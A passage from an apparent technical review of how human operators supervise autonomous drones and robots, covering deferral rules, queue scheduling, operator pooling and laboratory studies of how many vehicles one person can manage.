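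The paper tested a learner that assumed its true accuracy matched its record so far. Over 100 runs of one mathematics task, the share of questions it referred ranged from 15 to 31 percent and its regret from 11 to 10,658. The runs with the fewest referrals tended to do worst. The remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so that the machine keeps referring a kind of case until it has enough corrections to be confident. This gives the operator more work early on.

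Lykouris and Weng found that a different kind of learner can also fail. It made optimistic assumptions about uncertain posts and sent them for review only if the expected gain justified the delay. In one simulation, reviewers never saw a type of post that was harmful 95 percent of the time, because another type always took priority. Their solution reserves a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time whose review would help the system learn. With this method, a drone operator would sometimes see a case that matters little to the current mission ahead of one that matters more.

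### Fewer referrals or better ones

Any rule that refers fewer cases shortens the queue, even if it drops them at random, so a fair test has to separate the effect of referring fewer cases from the effect of choosing them well. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, do this for delivery robots that need people to load, unload and clean them. They replayed 33,079 transport requests from a German university hospital in a simulation, with assumed handling times and levels of urgency.

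A dispatch rule that forecast the demands on staff led to less lateness than one that ignored them, but it also sent out fewer robots. When the researchers compared the rules with random choices at the same volumes, almost all of the gain appeared to come from sending out fewer robots. However, more than half of the gain remained when they made both rules send out the same number. The rule without the forecast had been giving urgent deliveries to robots while the staff needed to unload them were busy.

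They also tried sending a robot only when idle staff could serve it. This halved the calls to staff and further reduced lateness, mostly because fewer robots went out. A moving threshold for drones needs the same comparison with random referral, because an army could also get the benefit of fewer referrals from a simple quota.

### Four cases on one screen

When several cases are waiting, the operator or the software has to choose which to answer next. Suppose these four cases arrived in alphabetical order, moments apart.

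| Case | Handling time | Cost of each minute's delay | Answer needed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: distant blur | 4 minutes | 1 point | 8 minutes |
| B: boat heading for a ferry route | 1 minute | 3 points | 7 minutes |
| C: boat about to leave the camera's view | 2 minutes | 2 points | 2 minutes |
| D: drone running low on battery | 1 minute | 2 points | 4 minutes |

Answering cases first come, first served requires no estimates of how important each case is or how long it will take. It also limits how long the machine waits for corrections, which is why Lykouris and Weng use it among posts that take a similar time to review. But here it makes three quick cases wait behind a slow, unimportant one.

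Smith's rule, named after a 1956 result in scheduling, ranks cases by the penalty per minute of delay divided by handling time, with the highest answered first. For example, case B takes one minute to handle and adds 3 points for each minute it is delayed, while case C takes two minutes and adds 2 points per minute. Answering B first delays C by one minute and adds 2 points, whereas answering C first delays B by two minutes and adds 6. If penalties rise steadily and all the cases are already waiting, swapping neighbouring cases whenever this lowers the penalty leads to the order with the lowest total.

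Under earliest deadline first, the operator answers whichever case will expire soonest. If any order can meet every deadline for a set of waiting cases, this one will. The table below shows the results for the four cases, and its last column is for an operator who takes twice as long over each case, perhaps because the pictures are poor.

| Rule | Order | Total cost of delay | Late | Late at half speed |
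|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C, D | 49 points | C, D | B, C, D |
| Smith's rule | B, D, C, A | 23 points | C | C, A |
| Earliest deadline first | C, D, B, A | 30 points | none | all four |

Earliest deadline first is the only one of the three rules that answers every case in time at normal speed, but at half speed it answers none in time. The operator starts with C, which needs four minutes but is due in two, so the work is wasted. By then it is too late to finish D in time, and the same happens with B and A. The rule always picks the case with the nearest deadline, and in an overload there is often too little time left to finish that case.

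Discarding cases that can no longer meet their deadlines would help. The operator would skip C, answer D and B on time, and then discard A. But a slow case that can only just meet its deadline can still use up the time needed for several quick ones.

Smith's rule works better under the overload because it favours cases that are quick to answer and harmful to delay, but it ignores deadlines. Even at normal speed it lets C sail out of view. If quick, urgent cases keep arriving, A may never get an answer.

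An index policy also scores each case and serves the one with the highest score, but the score can reflect what is likely to happen next. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applies such a policy to delivery robots that pass through a series of waypoints and may get stuck at any of them. An operator can free a stuck robot or steer a working one through a difficult stretch.

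A robot's score, called the Whittle index, is the hypothetical fee per moment of the operator's attention at which helping that robot stops being worthwhile. The index makes sense only if raising the fee never turns a robot that should be left alone into one that deserves help. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee this and can be checked one robot at a time. The work of computing the scores then grows in proportion to the number of robots, whereas the work of finding an exact solution grows exponentially. In their simulations, the index policy came close to the optimum and beat rules that looked only one or two steps ahead.

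Such a score would put the four cases above in much the same order as Smith's rule, because the penalty for delaying each one simply rises with time. It would be more useful if, say, drone A had a good chance of resolving the blur by flying closer.

### Why a separate score for each case can fail

That last possibility is a problem for every kind of score. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study AI agents that do office tasks for one person. Each agent lacks some piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person answers at most one question per period.

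Researchers have proved that no score computed from each task alone always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, each period of delay costs 4 for task A and 1 for task B, and searching has a 75 percent chance of finding A's answer and a 10 percent chance of finding B's. With only these two tasks, answering A first is slightly better, at a total expected cost of 6.100 against 6.135. Adding task C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 and an answer that searching can't find, makes answering B first better, at 7.360 against 7.650.

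The operator's time has become scarcer, although A and B are unchanged. While the operator answers B, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the operator free for C. If the operator answered A first, both B and C would probably have to wait. The same could happen with drones that can take a second look at a target while they wait.

An alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, calculates exactly how much each pair of tasks would delay each other if they shared the person, then adds up the penalties for these delays to estimate the effect of each decision. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two tasks that can only wait have penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay. The task with the lower penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds an average penalty of 2.

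In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average. It cut costs by 18 to 31 percent against three common but crude rules: always ask, ask in random order, and search once before asking. It saved only 1.1 percent against a policy that made good decisions for each task but ignored competition for the person's time, so most of the gain over the crude rules came from knowing when to ask. In separate simulations of larger sets, the saving from accounting for that competition grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48, so it matters more for a swarm than for a few drones.

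Wang and colleagues also let agents keep searching after asking a question and withdraw it if they find the answer. This lowered total cost in every setting they examined, but in 19 to 40 percent of settings the person answered more questions, because asking early had become less risky. A low number of referrals is therefore poor evidence that a system uses its operator well.

### Assumptions that fail in war

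Most of these models assume that the human answer is correct. Alves and colleagues allow for mistakes, but their analysts are simulated. If the operator in the drone example gets one doubtful case in ten wrong, every referral is worth 10 points less. Each threshold in the table then falls by ten percentage points, and the software stops referring at six waiting cases instead of eight. Operators who hurry as the queue grows would lower that limit further.

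The models also need someone to set numerical penalties for errors and delay. Moderate mistakes in the probabilities may not matter much. When Wang and colleagues gave their policy wrong probabilities, its average penalty stayed within 0.74 percent of the optimum, although the worst single case was 10 percent above it. Changing the penalties can have a larger effect. If the penalty for a wrong decision by the drone software rises from 100 points to 1,000, the threshold with eight cases waiting rises from 50 percent to 95 percent, and the software again refers nearly every doubtful case. There is no accepted number of points for attacking a fishing boat by mistake, so whoever chooses the number also decides how much human review continues when many cases are waiting.

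Finally, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes that cases arrive independently and that the machine's accuracy at each confidence level is fixed. Lykouris and Weng allow arrivals and staffing to vary, but still assume that each type of post stays as harmful as before. The unfamiliar decoy from the previous section breaks both assumptions. Suppose all 20 drones in a larger fleet detect such a decoy at the same time, and each assigns a 70 percent probability to its being a real target. Under the thresholds in the table, the software refers the first four cases and decides the other 16 itself. If its errors were independent, it would get about five of those wrong. But the drones run the same software and are detecting the same kind of decoy, so it could easily get all 16 wrong.

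An enemy who knew about the rule could also exploit it by releasing cheap decoys until the software stopped referring cases, then sending in the real boats. A commander could exempt some decisions, such as attacks, from the moving threshold. Those cases would join the queue however long it was, and the drones would take their default action if the operator didn't answer by the deadline.

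## Sharing one queue among several operators

If the invented drone fleet needs a second operator, each operator can look after a fixed share of the drones, or both can take cases from a pooled queue, as Waymo's remote agents do for its robotaxis. With separate queues, one operator can sit idle while cases pile up for the other. Pooling prevents that, but it gives operators cases from drones they don't know, and it can leave nobody feeling responsible for the backlog.

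### Two operators and 40 drones

As before, each drone refers a case every 10 minutes and the average case takes 24 seconds. If each operator has 20 drones, 80 percent of new cases arrive while their operator is busy, and these wait 2 minutes on average. The mean wait across all cases, including those that start immediately, is 1.6 minutes.

In a pooled queue, a case waits only if both operators are busy. The chance of that is $2\rho^2/(1+\rho)$, or 71 percent at a utilisation of 0.8. A case that does wait moves up twice as fast, because two people are clearing the queue. Four cases now arrive each minute and the pair can handle five, so the mean wait is

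$$W = \frac{2\rho^2}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{2\mu-\lambda} = 0.71 \times \frac{1}{5-4} = 0.71 \text{ minutes}$$

Pooling cuts the wait by more than half with the same people and the same drones. If late cases stay in the queue, the share of cases that miss a one-minute deadline falls from 49 to 26 percent. Larger pools shorten the wait further, and ten operators sharing 200 drones would start on a case after 5 seconds on average. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey) cites a 1981 proof that a shared queue has a shorter average wait than separate queues whenever cases arrive at random and pooling doesn't change how fast people work.

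Fan-out assumes that each drone belongs permanently to one operator or crew. In *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, done at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with the US Air Force's drones in mind, Bush (2015) compared this fixed assignment with sending crews to whichever drones needed them. The shared crews performed better, but the comparison used queueing theory and didn't test people, so it can't settle whether real crews would work as well on unfamiliar aircraft.

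Pooling does much less to increase the size of the fleet. If the two operators accepted the old wait of 1.6 minutes, they could take on only four more drones, and each would be busy 88 percent of the time. A NASA presentation lists four operators for 400 aircraft as a long-term goal for small delivery drones, after an initial goal of one for four. Reaching the long-term goal depends mainly on drones that seldom need help, because if each case took 24 seconds and the four operators were busy 70 percent of the time, each drone could refer a case only once every 57 minutes.

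### The cost of an unfamiliar case

An operator who picks up a case from an unfamiliar drone has to find out what the drone was looking for and what a colleague has already decided about the boats nearby. If the average case takes longer as a result, operators are busy more often and the queue clears more slowly.

| Extra handling time | Average case | Utilisation | Mean wait in the pooled queue |
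|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 seconds | 80% | 0.71 minutes |
| 5% | 25.2 seconds | 84% | 1.0 minutes |
| 10% | 26.4 seconds | 88% | 1.5 minutes |
| 15% | 27.6 seconds | 92% | 2.5 minutes |
| 20% | 28.8 seconds | 96% | 5.6 minutes |
| 25% | 30 seconds | 100% | no limit |

If handling takes 20 percent longer, the pair can handle 4.17 cases a minute instead of 5. Both operators are then busy at once 94 percent of the time, and a case that has to wait does so for an average of $1/(4.17-4)$, or 6 minutes. The average wait across all cases, including those handled immediately, is therefore 5.6 minutes. The pool loses its advantage over separate queues when handling takes about 11 percent longer, or two and a half seconds more per case.

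That allowance is a little larger than it looks, because some cases would go by chance to the person who last dealt with that drone. With two operators, about half would, so each of the other cases could take about five seconds longer before the gain disappeared. In a pool of ten, nine cases in ten would be unfamiliar to the operator who received them, but a large pool also starts with a larger advantage. Even if handling took 20 percent longer, ten operators would start on a case after about a minute on average.

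Pooling also helps only when the operators are busy at different times. If smoke makes all 20 of one operator's drones refer a case at once, help from a free colleague raises the number of cases started within a minute from three to six. If the smoke covers all 40 of the two operators' drones, 34 cases are not started within a minute, whether or not the operators share a queue.

Every operator also has to be reachable. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for several operators and robots that explore caves or buildings with only short-range radios. A robot that needs a quick confirmation can get it from any operator. If it needs someone to steer it, other robots have to leave the search and form a chain of relays.

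### Pairs of people with 24 robots

Trials with people have not found a gain close to the one in the formula. In one series of experiments, pairs of operators supervised 24 simulated robots that searched a cluttered office building for victims. In some pairs each operator had 12 robots, and in others the two operators shared all 24. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, had the operators plan the robots' routes. Pairs that divided the robots did marginally better, covering more ground but finding no more victims. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Teams for Teams*, also tested robots that planned their own routes, and called the effects of team organisation equivocal. Lewis, Lee and Chien (2011) made the same comparison in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*. According to Gao and colleagues, that study found no significant difference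 in performance and a slightly lower workload for pairs that shared.

None of these robots referred doubtful cases to the operators, who had to spot victims on small video feeds. Operators who shared robots had twice as many feeds to watch. The researchers had expected pooling to help mainly when robots got stuck, since any free operator could rescue them, but the robots seldom needed rescuing. The experiments may therefore understate how much pooling would help with referrals, where software flags the cases that need attention.

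In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at 30 pairs of operators that shared their robots and could organise themselves as they liked. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, twelve divided them up, and seven settled on neither. The pairs with joint control found more victims and marked their positions more accurately than the pairs that divided the robots, but they missed more of the victims who appeared on camera.

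These differences may not be due to joint control, because eight of the eleven joint pairs had robots that navigated by themselves, compared with three of the twelve divided pairs, and self-navigation had all three effects on its own. A test that took navigation into account showed that team organisation affected the number of victims found per square metre searched, but the result was only narrowly significant. Sharing also caused confusion. Operators later deleted nearly half of the marks they made in the shared arrangement, compared with about 16 percent when they had their own robots.

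Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, ran a similar experiment with 24 new pairs, half of them pooled. Pooled and unpooled pairs found similar numbers of victims. Pooled operators reported a lower workload, and the difference was clearest for the more heavily loaded member of each pair. Partners' scores differed more in pooled pairs, which suggests that the better searcher took on more of the work.

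The pooled pairs spent more time coordinating, talking for an average of 178 seconds in each 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for the others. If the two drone operators talked that much more and could do nothing else while talking, their cases would in effect take about a tenth longer at 80 percent utilisation. That would cancel nearly all of the gain from pooling. However, pooled pairs that talked more made fewer errors.

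Gao and colleagues then built a simulation that reproduced these results and used it to test different pairs of operators. When one operator took up to six times as long per task, working with separate robots kept that person busy about three times as long as the partner, while sharing a pool reduced this to about one and a half times. The number of missed victims also rose more slowly in the pool. Sharing helped little when tasks arrived evenly, and if one partner slacked off between tasks, sharing divided the work less evenly than using separate robots.

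### When nobody owns the backlog

Evidence from a hospital suggests that people work differently when they share a queue. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, analysed 231,081 patient records from a Californian emergency department. Patients originally waited in one queue, and a doctor took responsibility for a patient only once the patient had a bed. In August 2008, part of the department began assigning each patient to a doctor on arrival.

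The final version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* associates separate queues with a 9 percent shorter wait and a 17 percent shorter stay, relative to a control group. For an average patient of medium severity, this meant 4 minutes less waiting and a visit 39 minutes shorter overall. Queueing theory predicts instead that splitting a shared queue makes waits longer.

Interviews and observation suggested that doctors with their own patients and beds had more control over the flow of patients and felt more responsible for it. For example, they could chase up a scan to free a bed for the next person on their list. Song and colleagues also point to social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard when a group shares the work. Near the end of a shift, a doctor in the pooled system could slow down and leave the next patient to a colleague. Further analysis ruled out skimping on care by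 the faster doctors.

In the drone example, separate queues would match the pooled one if operators worked about 15 percent faster when they had their own drones. That speedup seems unlikely for someone who judges a photograph in 24 seconds and has no scans to follow up. It is more plausible when a case lasts an hour, as when an operator follows a suspicious boat while other sensors check it. Publishing the number of cases each person clears might discourage loafing in a pool, but it would also reward careless approvals.

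### A spotter and a specialist

Operators can also divide the work by type instead of by drone. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robot arms that were learning laboratory tasks such as moving test tubes. A floor operator watched the robots, decided which needed help and tidied up after failures. A teleoperator at a virtual-reality station took control of each robot selected by the floor operator or by a program trained on the floor operator's past choices.

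Teleoperation could take weeks or months to learn, so it made sense to spare the teleoperator from watching and walking about. After training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of attempts and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks an hour as before. But these results are about the training method. Zhai and colleagues divided the roles the same way throughout, so their experiments can't show whether two people who each did both jobs would have done as well.

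Queueing theory suggests that splitting the roles makes hard cases wait longer. Suppose each of the four cases a minute needs a 12-second look, and a quarter of them need another 48 seconds of close study. The total work is the same as before. If one person does all the first looks and the other does all the close study, both are busy 80 percent of the time. Easy cases wait 0.8 minutes on average, but hard ones wait in two queues for a total of 4 minutes. If both operators did both jobs from one shared queue, the average wait would be about 1.1 minutes for every case. If they did both jobs from separate queues, it would be 2.4 minutes, because some easy cases would get stuck behind hard ones.

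Compared with a pool, splitting the roles therefore gets easy cases answered slightly faster but makes hard ones wait almost four times as long. It can still be the best choice if only one of the two operators is qualified to decide the hard cases, or if one decides them much more quickly or accurately.

People sometimes specialise without being told to. Whetten and colleagues gave individuals and pairs a simulated task with six bomb-sniffing robots and eight minesweeping robots. In many pairs, one person concentrated on bombs and the other on mines. On average, the partner who found more mines found 26 and the other found 4. Pairs that specialised more on mines found more of them, but there was no such pattern for bombs.

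Pairs found about 30 mines between them, only slightly more than the 28 found by someone working alone, because the remaining mines were harder to find. But members of pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander, so the second person mostly gave the operators more attention to spare for other tasks.

### Many operators with many aircraft

NASA and the aviation industry call an arrangement in which several pilots share a larger number of aircraft "m:N". It already exists on a small scale. By November 2024, five American companies had approval to deliver packages this way in limited areas, according to Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. A NASA-sponsored working group set out to find the ideal ratio of pilots to aircraft and concluded that no single number would do. Research presented at its 2025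 meeting found that the amount of communication required affected pilots' workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did, as Commercial UAV News reported. The group now has a team that studies roles and handovers, since a pilot may have to pass on aircraft when a mechanical failure or crowded airspace creates too much work, as Urban Air Mobility News describes in *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*

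Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and dispatchers how such handovers should work for large cargo aircraft. Over eight days in 2022, the experts discussed 25 hypothetical situations. Only two were designed to cover handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all 25.

When one aircraft is in trouble and its pilot has too much to do, the experts generally preferred that the pilot keep that aircraft and hand the healthy ones to colleagues. A colleague would need longer to understand the aircraft in trouble than a healthy one, and the delay would come at a bad time. They made an exception when a healthy aircraft was approaching a busy airport and the one in trouble was cruising, because the approach left less time for a handover. This is nearly the opposite of a pooled queue, which sends each doubtful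 case to whoever is free and leaves the routine drones with their current operators.

The experts wanted software to suggest colleagues with time to spare and to fill in a checklist of the aircraft's position, clearances and faults. The receiving pilot could review the flight before accepting it. They gave little support to keeping pilots on standby, because it would waste staff. These are informed opinions about operations that don't yet exist, and nobody in the study timed a handover.

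### Matching the arrangement to the work

Pooling is best for short cases that make sense on their own, such as a photograph of one boat, especially when the load shifts unpredictably between operators. The software should show the case's history and lock the case once someone opens it, so that two people don't answer it. Fixed assignment is better for long cases that depend on what happened earlier, or when the load is steady and even. A specialist second tier is worth adding, despite the extra queue, when few people have the skill or authority to decide, such as the authority to permit an attack, and the first tier can dismiss most cases quickly.

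Each operator could also be assigned a set of drones and take a colleague's cases only when idle. Some of the pooled pairs that Gao and colleagues observed did something similar, dividing the robots by number or location in advance and departing from the plan when necessary. This arrangement would send fewer cases to an operator unfamiliar with the drone, and every drone would still have someone responsible for it. But that responsibility has to move with the case, and the experts whom Wolter and Davikoff consulted couldn't agree on when it legally passes from one pilot to the next.

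## Laboratory experiments on the number of vehicles per operator

Most laboratory experiments test how many vehicles one person can supervise alone. Their results range from one vehicle to 16 or more, mostly because researchers gave participants different tasks and set different standards for good performance.

### Four attack drones

Cummings and Mitchell calculated the 36 percent cut in capacity from a simulator experiment with 12 people. Each supervised four drones sent to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had a map on one screen and a schedule on the other. They changed the plan when something unexpected happened, made sure that each drone armed and fired within its time window, and answered questions from a simulated commander.

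Nine of the 12 participants were military officers or were training to become officers, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. They trained for up to two hours and had to pass a practice mission. Each then ran two half-hour missions, one with 7 events that called for a new plan and one with 13.

The schedule came in four versions, with three people using each:

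- a table of times
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted future periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested how to spread the work
- a timeline with management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while an operator worked on their problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Some operators forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter missions and 72 percent in the busier ones, so faster decisions and a better-ordered queue would have helped with only about a third of the delay. Referring a doubtful case sends the operator an alert,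 which should shorten the waits from unnoticed problems if the operator notices it.

Cummings and Mitchell used wait times from the busier missions to calculate reductions in operator capacity of 36 to 67 percent. The smallest reduction, 36 percent, was for management by exception, in which the computer did the arming and firing. Even then, operators failed to notice when the plan needed changing.

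In the busier missions, people using the version that forecast busy periods had significantly longer queues than people with management by exception, and about the same as people with the plain table. Cummings and Mitchell traced this to a button for requesting a later attack time. Requests were almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead and sure to fail at the last moment, so operators had good reason to act early. But delaying one attack usually changed when the drone reached all its later targets, and following the computer's advice sometimes removed one clash but created another. Operators with nothing else to do kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Several long queues then formed late in the mission, when a number of difficult changes coincided.

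People who had the same timeline without the forecast didn't have this problem. A warning about future work can take attention from a drone that needs help now.

### What 12 people can show

The comparison between quiet and busy missions is the stronger part of the experiment because all 12 people flew both, so each person's quiet mission serves as a baseline for their busy one. Queueing and unnoticed problems both increased significantly with the number of events.

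The comparison between schedules is much weaker, because with three people per version, one unusually slow or forgetful person makes up a third of the group. The standard deviation of the unnoticed wait was 240 seconds, nearly as large as the average. Across all four versions, the differences in unnoticed waiting weren't statistically significant. The difference between the forecasting version and management by exception was barely significant, and only in the busy missions. The explanation of why forecasting backfired is plausible and fits what the operators did, but it rests on three people. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise.

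Because every operator had four drones, the experiment also couldn't show how many would be too many. The percentages come from a formula that counts some of the operator's time twice, as explained earlier.

The software recorded an unnoticed problem whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. No one asked the operators what they had noticed, so someone who had seen the problem and was still working out what to do could have been counted as unaware. The figure of 264 seconds may therefore be too high.

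### Missiles in flight and the 70 percent limit

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier experiments and listed the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in each. The highest was 12, from Cummings and Guerlain's experiment with Tomahawk missiles that an operator could redirect in flight.

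In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and sent them to new, urgent targets while doing other tasks. The missiles needed no help with flying or navigation. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where controllers' performance declines similarly with 17 aircraft compared with 10 or 11.

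The experiment is also one of three that Cummings and Mitchell cite for the 70 percent limit on utilisation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that the limit might apply to other kinds of work.

The limit is useful as a rough planning figure, but the evidence for a sharp threshold at 70 percent is weak. Performance held up with 12 missiles and fell with 16, and the experiment tested no numbers in between. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, had tested 42 students with the same three numbers of missiles, partly to check earlier estimates of how the number affects performance, but could not confirm them.

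The four-drone experiment shows a more serious weakness in utilisation as a measure. The largest delays built up while operators were doing nothing, because they didn't know that anything was wrong, and utilisation counts that time as idle. An operator who has lost track of half the fleet can therefore have a utilisation well below 70 percent, and a manager who relied on that figure might add more drones.

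### One drone or two

The lowest numbers come from experiments in which the operator also flies the drones or searches through their cameras. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), student pilots (24 according to the abstract, 36 according to the methods section) flew one or two simulated drones. For each drone, they had to fly to ten places and report what was there, watch the camera image for other targets on the way, and check the instruments for faults. Whenever they found a target, they had to circle it, zoom in and inspect it.

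The pilots did worse at all three tasks with two drones than with one. An autopilot improved their performance, as did replacing some of the information on the screen with spoken instructions and audible alarms. Both kinds of help also reduced the drop in performance caused by adding the second drone.

The researchers compared three theories of why two tasks interfere. The first is that people can do only one thing at a time, so a 20-second job and a 10-second job take 30 seconds together. The second is that an easy job leaves some attention to spare, so the two can overlap. The third is that jobs overlap more easily if they use different senses, such as sight and hearing. Pilots handled audible alarms largely in parallel with their other work, as the third theory predicts, but other results fitted the first two, and no single theory explained all the results.

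In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon with one drone, however, audible alarms helped pilots notice faults during easier work but not while they were inspecting a target. The researchers couldn't tell whether the pilots chose to ignore the alarm or were unable to switch away from the inspection. Operators also inspect a target when they judge a doubtful case, so they may not respond to an alert from a second drone while doing so.

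### Experienced operators

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied people who had operated military drones for years and found that the number of drones an operator could supervise varied widely with the task. In their first study, five reservists only had to check that each drone was working properly. They began with five drones and a paper checklist, and could see the data for only one drone at a time. Checking a drone took five minutes, and finding the cause of a fault took 13. The operators were exhausted in less than an hour and couldn't imagine supervising a sixth drone.

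The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and added colour-coded warnings. Operators now noticed most faults within about five seconds, whether they had five drones or ten. They reported losing control at the 17th drone when the warnings were grouped, and managed 15 to 17 drones when each appeared as a single icon on a map.

Next, the researchers added graphs that showed how each reading had changed over time. These helped operators find the cause of a fault in less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But the number of drones they could supervise fell to 10, because they spent more time working out what was wrong. The same five people tested the designs in order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain the drop in the number of drones.

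In a second study, ten operators controlled the cameras and kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42 percent of the time with two linked drones, compared with 31 percent with one. The second drone helped because both followed the same vehicle and the operator had to steer only one camera at a time. The operators often set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up.

Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end of the test when they had three drones and three separate jobs: guarding a building, following any suspicious vehicle that left it, and scanning a shoreline. Each test lasted four minutes and contained eight events, or one every 30 seconds on average, and no two happened at once.

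In a later study, better tools let operators manage three drones whose cameras all watched one building. Operators could tell a camera to revisit a list of points or follow another drone's camera. With four drones, however, they felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

### Consent or exception

Designers have often hoped to overcome such limits with management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared it with management by consent and manual control, for up to four simulated vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that management by consent produced the best performance, the best situation awareness and the most trust in the system. The four-drone experiment, by contrast, favored management by exception, which reduced capacity the least.

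The difference may come from the kind of decision that was automated. In the four-drone experiment, the computer fired only if a drone was at its assigned target, already armed and inside its time window, all of which software can check easily. Ruff and colleagues also varied the automation's reliability and found that when it was lower, trust declined as the number of vehicles grew. An operator who expects mistakes has to check each action before the time to veto it runs out, which can be harder than approving actions one at a time.

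Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, tested management by exception with more people and more vehicles. Sixty-four participants sent teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots into a building to collect objects. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a named American city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying the object from its picture. After eight minutes the building exploded, destroying any robots still inside.

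Some participants had robots that chose their own destinations unless overruled within 15 seconds. Some had software that suggested two possible cities and was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. Others had both aids or neither. Only people with both collected significantly more objects than people with neither. The aids did not significantly change the number of robots lost.

People collected more objects as their teams grew from two robots to six, but increasing the team to eight brought no further significant gain. Larger teams also lost more robots. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost, so a lost robot counted the same as one missed object. By this score, teams of six or eight robots with both aids did best. If each robot had been worth ten objects, smaller teams would have looked much better.

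### From four aircraft to ten

NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology have studied how one person might supervise several air taxis or delivery drones. One resulting paper, covered by Aerospace America, has led some in the industry to treat four aircraft as a limit. A consultant who attended the paper's presentation told the magazine that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic", and called this the first practical indication of the right ratio of aircraft to operators.

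The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from the missile experiment. The researchers flew five real drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one. They compared four aircraft with ten using static mock-ups of the control screen. Operators who saw the ten-aircraft version worried about the amount of information and said it would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task and would probably require a new interface. They didn't measure how well anyone supervised five or ten aircraft.

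Operators also consistently said they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle routine work so they could deal with emergencies. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that findings from one kind of operation don't necessarily apply to another.

Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe another Langley experiment that tests awareness more directly. People watch recordings of several vehicles, are interrupted by a memory task, and answer questions about the situation at random moments. Their answers can show whether they failed to notice a problem or noticed it and hesitated, which the four-drone experiment could not show. In 2025, Langley was still developing its concept for moving from one vehicle per operator to several, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft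 systems*.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested people with up to 16 search munitions, weapons that look for their own targets. The table below compares their result with the others.

| Experiment | Operator's main task | Vehicles tested | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Fly, search and check for faults | 1 or 2 | Performance on each task | Worse with 2 on all three tasks |
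| Porat and colleagues, three separate jobs | Watch and steer cameras | 3 | Completion of the mission | 7 of 10 people gave up |
| Ruff and colleagues | Find targets | Up to 4 | Performance, awareness and trust | Consent better than exception |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Replan attacks | 4 | Waiting time | Calculated capacity down 36–67% |
| NASA Langley | Review screen designs | 4 and 10 (mock-ups) | Operators' opinions | 10 would change the task |
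| Crandall and colleagues | Direct robots and find cities | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Objects collected, robots lost | No clear gain beyond 6 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Redirect missiles | 8, 12 or 16 | Performance and awareness | Clearly worse with 16 |
| Carretta and colleagues | Attack ground targets | 4, 8 or 16 | Hit rate and efficiency | Same hit rate, lower efficiency |
| Porat and colleagues, health checks | Notice faults | 5 to 20 | Time to detect faults | 15–17 manageable |

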